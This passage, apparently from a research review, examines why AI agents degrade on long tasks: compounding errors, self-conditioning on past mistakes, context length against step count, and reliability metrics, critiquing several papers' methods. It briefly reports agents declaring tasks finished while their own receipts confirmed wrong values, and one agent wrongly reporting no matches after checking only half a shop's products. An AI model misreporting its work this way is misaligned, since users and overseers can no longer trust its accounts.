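To separate the effects of length and past mistakes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with an invented record in the same format and chose what share of those answers was wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the record is entirely correct, a drop since turn 1 can't come from past mistakes. Length may not explain the whole drop, though, because by turn 100 the totals are usually in the hundreds and slightly harder to add to. If accuracy at turn 100 drops further when more of the record is wrong, the errors must be responsible, because the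 conversation is the same length.

Accuracy fell both as the task got longer and as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Length affected larger models much less. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. But they still got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. One possible reason is that language models are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. A larger model may be better at picking up that pattern.

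The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. With their "thinking" mode on, they were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the record was all correct or all wrong. This may be because they learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers rather than likely text. It may also help that the software deletes their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they work out each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma3 models to write out their steps did not remove the effect.

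Asking the models to recheck their old totals helped Gemma3 early on but filled the context window sooner, and Qwen3's thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Dropping old turns from the conversation worked better, though this is only possible when the latest total is all the model needs.

Later evidence on reasoning is less encouraging. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem along with a conversation in which the model seemed to have already answered it wrongly. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on geometry problems, and by 36% on coding problems after five wrong attempts. Gemini got worse on the geometry problems too, although it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. These results may differ from those of the running-total test because Nam and colleagues repeated the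 same question, so the model could copy the wrong answer from the conversation, while each turn of the running-total test requires a new answer.

Training can help models ignore errors, but teaching them to fix their own is harder. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning on conversations with planted mistakes. Small models trained this way were 43% more accurate after earlier wrong answers than models with ordinary reinforcement learning, but they did not reliably get better at correcting themselves over several attempts. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on worked examples of errors and their corrections, which takes less compute. This brought no significant improvement even on simple tasks. Models that noticed a mistake often made the same one again, apparently because the planted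 errors differed from those the models made themselves.

### When the error is outside the conversation

An invented correct record helped in the running-total test because the total existed only in the conversation, so nothing elsewhere could contradict the record. An agent with tools can also leave mistakes in files and databases, and editing the conversation won't remove those.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens then. In one of their benchmarks, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, using tools to find the right entry for each square. They paused runs at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the record in different ways, and let either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished squares (usually including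 the wrong one) that ended up correct.

A truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised this score to 66%, from 51% with an empty note of the same length. In another version, Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the record to show the agent entering the right value originally, but left the wrong value in the grid. This lowered the score from 50% to 44%. The right value appeared in the conversation in both versions, but only the note made clear that there was a mistake to repair.

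Part of the gap may come from the 24-step limit, which most runs used up. But a second benchmark gave a similar result. When a write to a database failed, the success rate on the whole task was 45% with a truthful failure message and 28% with a false receipt saying that the write had succeeded. When the write had succeeded, the success receipt raised the rate from 38% to 49%. Hiding an agent's mistakes from it is therefore a poor general fix for self-conditioning, and a compaction summary that leaves out an unrepaired error could do real damage.

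Such errors are common. Of the 1,074 runs of the grid task that an agent declared finished, 393 ended with a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set.

### Two thousand steps in one reply

The running-total test also shows how much a model can do without stopping. Sinha and colleagues put more and more words into a single turn and looked for the largest number that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried managed more than about six, not even DeepSeek-V3. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. The gaps between the strongest reasoning models of 2025 were large:

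| Model | Steps in one reply at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the compounding law in reverse and is only a rough guide, because a model can check its sums while it reasons. A model also doesn't have to add a list of numbers in order. Sinha and colleagues then switched to multiplying chains of small matrices, where models are thought to be unable to take such a shortcut, and reasoning again made a large difference.

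These replies didn't involve using tools or waiting for results, so GPT-5's 2,176 steps are not comparable to the same number of steps in an agent run. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that language models must break down after a few dozen dependent operations.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the running-total test on the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models still struggle with long chains in other work. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for working 3D scenes in which each stage has to trigger the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short chains, and so did Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. But the models had to design the scenes as well as build them, so the decline may be due to planning rather than execution.

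### A half-life for agents

In METR's data, the natural unit of length is a minute of human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the compounding law holds there too, with minutes in place of steps. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard. If an agent's hazard is the same in every minute that a task would take a person, its probability of success on a task of length t is

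2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

The 80% horizon is the t for which 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, which gives

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × h

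Three stretches with an 80% chance of success each have about a 50% chance of all succeeding, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51. By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. If it was right, a long task would be a chain of subtasks that all have to succeed, and agents would be bad at recovering when one fails. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put their success rate at about 0.4% for 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the human curve might just combine people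 of different ability.

The 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, puts 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file, gives figures for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026 with ratios from about a quarter to a tenth. Noise could explain one low ratio, but probably not all of them.

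A ratio of a fifth means that success falls more gradually with task length than the half-life model predicts. For an agent with an 8-hour half-life, the model predicts 92% success on one-hour tasks and 3% on 40-hour tasks. METR's curve with the same 50% horizon and a ratio of a fifth gives 86% and 20%. Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty on METR's scale is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which conflicts with the model. Under the model, an agent with a 30-minute half-life should complete 95% of two-minute tasks but only half of the 30-minute ones.

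In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra number, k, for how the hazard changes. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, below 1 a falling one and above 1 a rising one. The estimates were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that the longer an agent has survived in a task, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. (Ord also noted that the Weibull curve makes 99% horizons a twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and that the data can't settle which is right.)

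### Why the curve can't settle it

That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve, because a mixture of tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within every task, but half of the tasks of each length are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Across both kinds, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Success drops from 73% on one-hour tasks to 58% on two-hour tasks, but only from 36% on eight-hour tasks to 34% on nine-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from easy tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

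Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved a general version of this result. If a curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon at most a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, it is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. METR's ratio is usually about a fifth, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these patterns.

When GPT-5 repeated a task, its runs mostly all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. Mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the average curve, so the curve for any single task must be steeper, possibly steep enough to mean a rising hazard. When Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's data, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the 2025 data and nine of the ten strongest in the 2026 data. When Zhao restricted the 2026 data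 to tasks that people had been timed on, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for none of the ten.

Even that result depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR can't test this with its data because it has each task at only one length. Zhao therefore built tasks that could be shortened, using chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, did 24 calculations in one version, and the same 24 followed by 24 more in the other. It got the first 24 all right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The gap appeared again in three repeats with the same model. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the gap was 32 percentage points at lengths of 48 and 96.

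So identical steps became harder because they belonged to a longer task. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though these added only 144 tokens. In one of the repeats, the error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it went on to step 48. Both models reasoned before answering, which fixed self-conditioning in the running-total test but evidently doesn't stop a longer task from making some steps harder.

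Splitting the task did help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate returned to about the level of the short version. On a real project, someone would first have to make sure the halfway result was correct.

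## Number of steps against length of context

When Zhao split a long chain of calculations in two, the model had fewer steps to complete and also less text to read. The two grow together in almost every agent run, because each step adds its result to the conversation. If the length of the context causes the decline, the harness can clear out old text and the agent should recover. If the number of steps causes it, clearing text won't help and may delete something the agent needs.

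### The same problem in a longer input

The simplest test of length is to give a model the same problem with more text around it. In an early finding known as "lost in the middle", Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models do worse when the relevant information is in the middle of a long input. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on tasks that stayed the same while the input grew. In one task, the model had to find a sentence with the best writing advice from a college classmate. The sentence was placed in 11 different positions, which made no notable difference, but models became less reliable as the text got longer. They did even worse when the text also contained a similar but wrong answer, such as advice from a college professor.

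A longer context may make a model less accurate even when it can retrieve the facts it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays between the facts of a problem and the question. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, and even when they masked the filler so that the model couldn't see it but it still took up positions in the context. Larger models were mostly less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on school maths problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on the maths problems. A Claude model was the exception and lost 68 points on MMLU.

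Liu (2026), who has no connection to the earlier paper, argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking is not a fair test of length. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler, such as random words, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, the model was right only about half the time, probably because such gaps never occur in training. About 4,000 tokens of blank spaces also cut the model's accuracy on MMLU from 59% to 36%, while ordinary filler lowered it by less than 2 points.

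Liu blames competition instead. When the filler was other statements about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in contexts of 8,000 tokens or more. But some of those statements gave the river a different code, and nothing showed which was right, so even a perfect reader could only have guessed. Chroma's near misses are better evidence because each of its questions had a single right answer. An agent's history probably contains many near misses, such as old versions of a file.

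Newer models that reason before answering can reason less when the context is longer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages of Shakespeare in front of olympiad maths problems. Qwen3.5-27B then wrote 43% less reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.5 points. In the reasoning they examined closely, most of the cut came after the model had found its first answer, so it was mainly double-checking less. They confirmed this by removing the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and letting the model write 64 new ones. The model stopped reasoning within those 64 tokens 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front, and 21% of the time with none. An agent deep into a run might likewise understand its task but check its work less.

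Plain retrieval has improved very quickly. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, similar requests appear throughout a long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% at a million tokens, and GPT-5.4 at 36.6% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in that same range, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The best models can now find one item among near-copies in a very long context, but the test doesn't show whether they reason about that item as carefully as they would in a short context.

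Agents also do much worse when there is more to read. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) used 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same and increased the material in the accounts from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 72% to 21.3%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, reports a similar fall for web agents, from 40–50% to below 10%, when researchers embedded the same task in a longer history. These web agents mostly lost track of their goal and got stuck in loops.

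A longer set of emails takes more steps to read. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, agents made more tool calls as the material grew, until the number levelled off at a length of about 96,000 tokens. One agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop that had over 200 and reported that none matched. At 256,000 tokens, the material didn't fit in Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, so the harness cut off the oldest text. The falling success rates could come from the length, the extra steps or the missing text.

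### One task in three versions

Mittal tried to separate steps from length in a study of nine models and 10,664 runs. There were four kinds of task. The model had to keep track of several account balances, follow one variable through a series of changes, apply a series of edits to a short piece of text, or use a tool to follow a chain of look-ups. For the first three kinds, Mittal gave models the same problems, with 2 to 32 operations, in three versions:

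| Version | What the model receives | Logit slope per doubling of steps | Success at 32 steps, if 80% at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | One instruction per turn, with the whole conversation | −0.44 | 41% |
| Shortened context | The same turns, with only recent history and some carried-over state | −0.69 | 20% |
| One prompt | All the instructions at once | −0.40 | 45% |

A logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. A slope of −0.44 means that each doubling of the number of steps multiplies the odds by e^−0.44, or about 0.64. If a model succeeds 80% of the time at two steps, its odds are 4 to 1. At 32 steps, which is four doublings, its odds are 4 × 0.64⁴, or about 0.69 to 1, a success rate of 41%. The last column uses the same starting point for all three versions for comparison, but in the experiment, models did best with the full history at every length.

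Shortening the context made the decline steeper, whereas Mittal argues that it should have slowed the decline if long contexts were the problem. The difference is very unlikely to have arisen by chance (p = 0.000003). Putting everything in one prompt made no clear difference to the slope, so the back-and-forth of a conversation doesn't seem to be the cause either. Mittal concludes that models fail because they have to carry out many dependent steps, and warns developers against cutting old text from the context to save money.

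Step accuracy fell from 58% to 44% within the longer runs. The number of steps, the length of the context, or both could have caused the fall, because late steps come after more steps and more text.

### Less text or less information

The shortened version also takes information away from the model. Mittal says that the model "loses the scaffold of its own prior reasoning" when the harness removes earlier turns. The steeper decline could therefore mean that length does no harm, or that it does some harm but less than losing information does. Dropping old turns helped in the running-total test, but there the model needed only the latest total.

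Losing information can be very costly even when the context is short. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, had GPT-5.6 Luna carry out tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, with different ways of limiting its history:

| History the agent could see | Success | Average steps | Longest input (average, tokens) |
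|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84.1% | 12.1 | 12,500 |
| Recent steps only | 53.2% | 30.0 | 7,100 |
| A summary, with improved instructions for writing it | 84.7% | 16.6 | 9,000 |

Keeping only recent steps barely affected success on easy tasks, but it cut success on hard ones from 69.8% to 18.5%. The good summary prevented nearly all of this drop with only a slightly longer context, so missing information must have caused most of the drop.

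The agent with only recent steps in its context also took more than twice as many steps. Shortening the context can make a run longer because an agent that forgets what it has read will read it again, which is another problem when comparing number of steps with length of context. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed and the harness kept only a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated finished work, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

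A context can be shortened without losing much. Zeng and colleagues let GPT-5.2 process tool results with code, so that only the final output entered its context. At 128,000 tokens of material, this raised the model's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3%, while replacing its history with a summary lowered the rate to 36.0%. The code probably helped in other ways too, since one short program can replace many tool calls.

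The one-prompt version in Mittal's experiment doesn't isolate length either, because every extra operation makes the prompt longer. Finding no clear difference between two slopes is also weaker than finding that they are equal. The 32 short instructions probably come to a few thousand tokens at most, so even if length did no harm at that scale, it could still do harm at 200,000 tokens.

### Trouble in the numbers

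The tool-use task has the most dramatic results. Mittal tested it only with the full history. These are the shares of runs that succeeded:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
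| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mittal writes that eight of the nine models were at or near the ceiling at two steps, but the table shows seven. Llama-3.2-1B never succeeded, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite succeeded in only a fifth of its two-step runs. Some models also did better on longer tasks, which a simple compounding of errors can't explain. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, did better at 8 steps than at 4, and better again at 16. Every share in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, so there were probably about 15 runs per cell. If so, Qwen2.5-7B went from one success to five, which could easily be luck. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's poor result at two steps may have had little to do with the number of steps, since 21% of runs across the study contained a reply that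 the software couldn't read as a valid action.

The general collapse by 16 steps is too large to be luck, but the models tested were small or old. Newer ones keep going for much longer. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% on hard tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. Its score rose fairly steadily, by about a third of a point per extra step, and its efficiency score hardly changed. This shows that 16 steps is not a general limit for agents. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would do well on Mittal's test, because mistakes are easier to recover from in web tasks than in a chain of look-ups.

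Mittal also estimates how often agents would succeed at the lengths of well-known benchmarks, and says these estimates come from the mean per-step reliability, 0.61, and the compounding law. That law gives a success rate of 0.61⁸, or about 2%, at eight steps, but Mittal reports 42%.

Averaging could explain the gap, since the law gives too low a figure when it is applied to the average of very different reliabilities. In an invented mixture of models and tasks, 24% of the combinations never fail, 20% get 95% of steps right, 10% get 90% right, and the other 46% get only 20% right. Their mean reliability is also 0.61.

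| Steps | Law applied to the mean of 0.61 | Mittal's estimate | Average over the invented mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.0006 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 30 | almost 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The mixture comes very close to all five estimates, so Mittal may have calculated success for each combination first and averaged afterwards, which somebody could check using the public raw data. If so, the paper describes its method wrongly, and the estimates don't describe any particular agent. Nearly all of the 24% at a hundred steps would come from combinations that almost never fail, while most of the others would have no chance of succeeding.

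### Better evidence that the count matters

The conclusion that the number of steps matters more may still be right, because other studies support it. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave sixteen models lists of easy items and asked for an overall answer, such as how many film reviews were positive. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given the item alone. With 2,000 items, every model's success rate was below 20%. They then tested only the cheaper models on items with irrelevant sentences added, which more than doubled the average item length. This barely changed the success rate at any given number of items.

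This separates the number of reviews from the length of the context fairly well, though the reviews don't depend on one another as an agent's steps do. The padding also repeated the same few sentences, which may be the easiest kind of text to ignore. The collapse at 2,000 items could happen even if models don't get worse as they go along. Only an exact total counted as correct, so a model that judged 99.9% of reviews correctly, with no errors cancelling out, would still succeed only 14% of the time.

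Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent coding agents in *ProgramDistill*. They removed features from web applications and asked the agents to restore them by studying a working copy. In the harder tasks, up to eight features depended on one another. As the number of features rose from one to eight, the median input per step grew from 47,500 tokens to 107,500 and the average success rate fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. But success fell almost as much, from 82.6% to 24.2%, among runs whose inputs averaged between 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. Among tasks with the same number of features, runs with longer inputs did only slightly worse.

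Grouping runs by length after they finish is a weaker method than setting the length in advance. For example, an agent that gives up early will have a short context and a failed task, which would hide some of the harm that length does. Adding features also does more than add steps of equal difficulty. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 96% of tasks with one missing feature. If eight features were eight independent tasks of that kind, it should have restored all of them 72% of the time (0.96⁸), but it did so 32% of the time. The gap may arise because the later features are harder in themselves, or because it is hard to rebuild several connected parts at once.

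### Equal steps, equal information, different lengths

An evaluator could test the effect of context length alone by stopping an agent halfway through the account-balance task and giving it the correct balances and the next instruction, preceded by anything from zero to 500,000 tokens of old text. The balances and instruction would be the same in every run, so if accuracy fell as the old text grew, length would be the cause. Half of the runs could use unrelated text and the other half out-of-date balances, clearly labelled as old, to show whether competition from the old balances matters more than length.

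The evaluator would then do the reverse, keeping the context at 100,000 tokens and comparing the second step with the thirty-second. As real steps accumulated, the harness would remove an equal amount of filler. The agent would again start from correct balances each time, so that an early mistake couldn't count against it twice. Some of the agent's earlier answers would have to stay in the context, and the evaluator would need to correct any errors in them, because past errors can cause new ones.

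Min and colleagues have already done part of this. They restored the apps to their exact state at each of 197 points where a summary had replaced the agent's history. From each point, they let the agent finish the task nine times with the history it had before the summary and nine times with the summary. The summary made the rest of the run longer at 151 points and less successful at 47, but it lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points at only 11. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of context length from the effect of losing information, and their contexts were short. The same method would test the effect of length if filler were added to the full history instead of summarising it.

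OpenAI's Codex now keeps more information when its context fills up. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Codex with that model can take notes that carry over from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. Old text then takes up no room until the agent retrieves it, but each search adds a step.

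## Repeated attempts at tasks of increasing length

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task once would complete it again. An agent that averages 80% might succeed every time on four-fifths of its tasks and fail every time on the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of success on every task. The first agent is easier to rely on, because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

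Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how this kind of reliability changes with the length of a task. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by estimated human working time, with 33 from each domain in each group. Fixing a single counting error in a program, a short software task, takes an agent four to six steps, while adding a login system to a web application, a long one, takes 15 to 25. The very long tasks would take a person two hours or more.

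Each model attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. One harness was a standard loop, and the other added a notepad whose contents the agent saw at every step.

### Four measures

Pass^k is the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed. If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its pass^3 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Khanal and colleagues define a "reliability decay curve" as pass^k plotted against task length, and add three other measures.

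Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of two short tasks and two long ones. Each task has four equal parts, and the agent passes an attempt only if it completes all four parts.

| Task | Parts completed in the three attempts | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Short A | 4, 4, 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Short B | 4, 4, 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Long C | 4, 4, 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Long D | 4, 1, 1 | 1 of 3 |

The single-attempt success rate, called pass@1, falls from 83% on the short tasks to 50% on the long ones. Pass^3, the share of tasks the agent passed on all three attempts, falls from 50% to zero, because the only task it passed every time, task A, is a short one.

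The graceful degradation score gives partial credit. The agent completed 22 of 24 parts in its short attempts and 17 of 24 in its long ones, so its score falls from 0.92 to 0.71. The third attempt at task C counts as a failure under pass^3 but earns 0.75 here.

The variance amplification factor is the variance of results on longer tasks divided by the variance on shorter ones. For pass-or-fail results with a pass rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p). This gives 0.139 for the short tasks and 0.25 for the long ones, so the factor is 1.8.

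The meltdown onset point is the step at which an agent's choice of tools becomes erratic. Khanal and colleagues look at the last five tool calls and calculate their entropy, a measure of variety:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. The entropy is zero if all five calls go to the same tool, 0.97 bits if three go to one tool and two to another, and 2.32 bits if each goes to a different tool. A run counts as a meltdown when the entropy rises above 1.711 bits.

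### Software falls, document work barely moves

The partial-credit scores, averaged over all ten models in the standard harness, depend heavily on the kind of work:

| Domain | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Agents may hold up so well on document work because their runs hardly get longer as the tasks do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25. Mittal also found that the kind of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the model did.

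Some of the fall in software may have come from runs reaching their token limit. The harness stopped any run that used 120,000 input tokens. If that total includes the conversation re-sent at each step, and each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run reaches the limit at step 15, the minimum for a typical long software task. Some runs lasted more than 30 steps, so their steps must have added fewer tokens. Counting the runs that hit the limit would show how much it mattered.

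The cap may also explain why the notepad didn't help. No model scored higher with it on the longer tasks, and Kimi K2.5's score fell by 0.14. Writing notes takes steps, and the harness re-sends the notes every time, so the notepad uses up the same budget.

Pass@1 fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues' decay curves show this single-attempt rate, not pass^3. Each group has 99 tasks, and every percentage behind the curves is a multiple of 1/99, so the curves probably use only one result per task. They therefore leave out much of what the repeated attempts could reveal. For example, DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 79.8% of very long tasks, but its pass^3 could be anywhere from 51% to 79.8%.

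Khanal and colleagues also report that the ranking of models by success rate differs between short and very long tasks. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B are nearly level on short tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but score 34.3% and 54.5% on very long ones. Someone choosing between them based on a short test could easily pick the wrong one for long tasks. Overall, though, the two rankings are fairly similar. The same four models lead both, and the rank correlation is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. GLM-4.5 Air drops from first to fourth, but it led on short tasks by only one task in 99.

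The paper also claims that success falls faster than the compounding law predicts, because agents that make one error tend to make more, but eight of the ten models did better than predicted. The calculation treats long tasks as about four times the length of short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long ones, and it managed only 22.2%. Mistral 24B succeeded on 62.6% of long tasks, against a prediction of 30%.

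Clustered errors would also have the opposite effect, raising the chance of completing a long task above what the law predicts.

### A variance factor that mostly repeats the pass rate

The four strongest models had variance factors between 2.37 and 2.60, while the weakest had 0.26. Khanal and colleagues conclude that a high factor is a sign of capability. The reason is mostly arithmetic, as their own pass rates show:

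| Model | Pass rate, short and medium | Pass rate, long and very long | Reported factor | Ratio of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The variance of pass-or-fail results is highest at a pass rate of 50%, so it rises when a model drops from 94% to 83% and falls when a model drops from 18% to 5%. The factor therefore adds little to the pass rates. It also can't show whether an agent is inconsistent. If the agent in the earlier example had passed task C three times and never passed task D, its factor would still be 1.8, even though its results on each long task would be perfectly consistent.

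*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that separates the two cases. It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task's value is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes half the time. Of two agents that average 80%, the one that always succeeds on the same four-fifths of tasks scores 1, and the one with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36.

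Three attempts per task are too few for this measure to be accurate. Three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time, so an agent with no consistency would score about 0.33 on average.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Their measure of reliability combined an agent's consistency with how well it copes with changes, such as a failing tool or a reworded request, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

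### Four different tools in five calls

A meltdown usually means that an agent starts to loop, contradict itself or act aimlessly. Agents running simulated businesses have also had meltdowns. On very long tasks, Khanal and colleagues counted meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. These two models also had the highest partial-credit scores, while most weaker models had no meltdowns. The researchers suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious plans, which sometimes lead to meltdowns, while weak models follow simple routines and never get far enough to have one.

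But some strong models didn't fit this pattern. Kimi K2.5 matched DeepSeek V3's 79.8% success rate on very long tasks and had meltdowns in only 4% of runs, and GLM-4.5 Air had no meltdowns.

The larger problem is what the threshold detects. Five calls to three different tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, and five calls to four different tools have 1.92. A threshold of 1.711 therefore just means that the agent used at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads another file is over the threshold, though this is a sensible way to fix a bug. An agent that runs the same useless search five times has an entropy of zero. (This assumes that the measure ignores the arguments of each call. If it included them, reading five different files would give the maximum entropy, and nearly every run would count as a meltdown.)

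Khanal and colleagues describe a typical spiral as "calling the same tool repeatedly with minor argument variants", which would lower the entropy of tool names, not raise it. Their harness also ends a run if the agent makes an identical call three times within six steps, so the most obvious loops end early.

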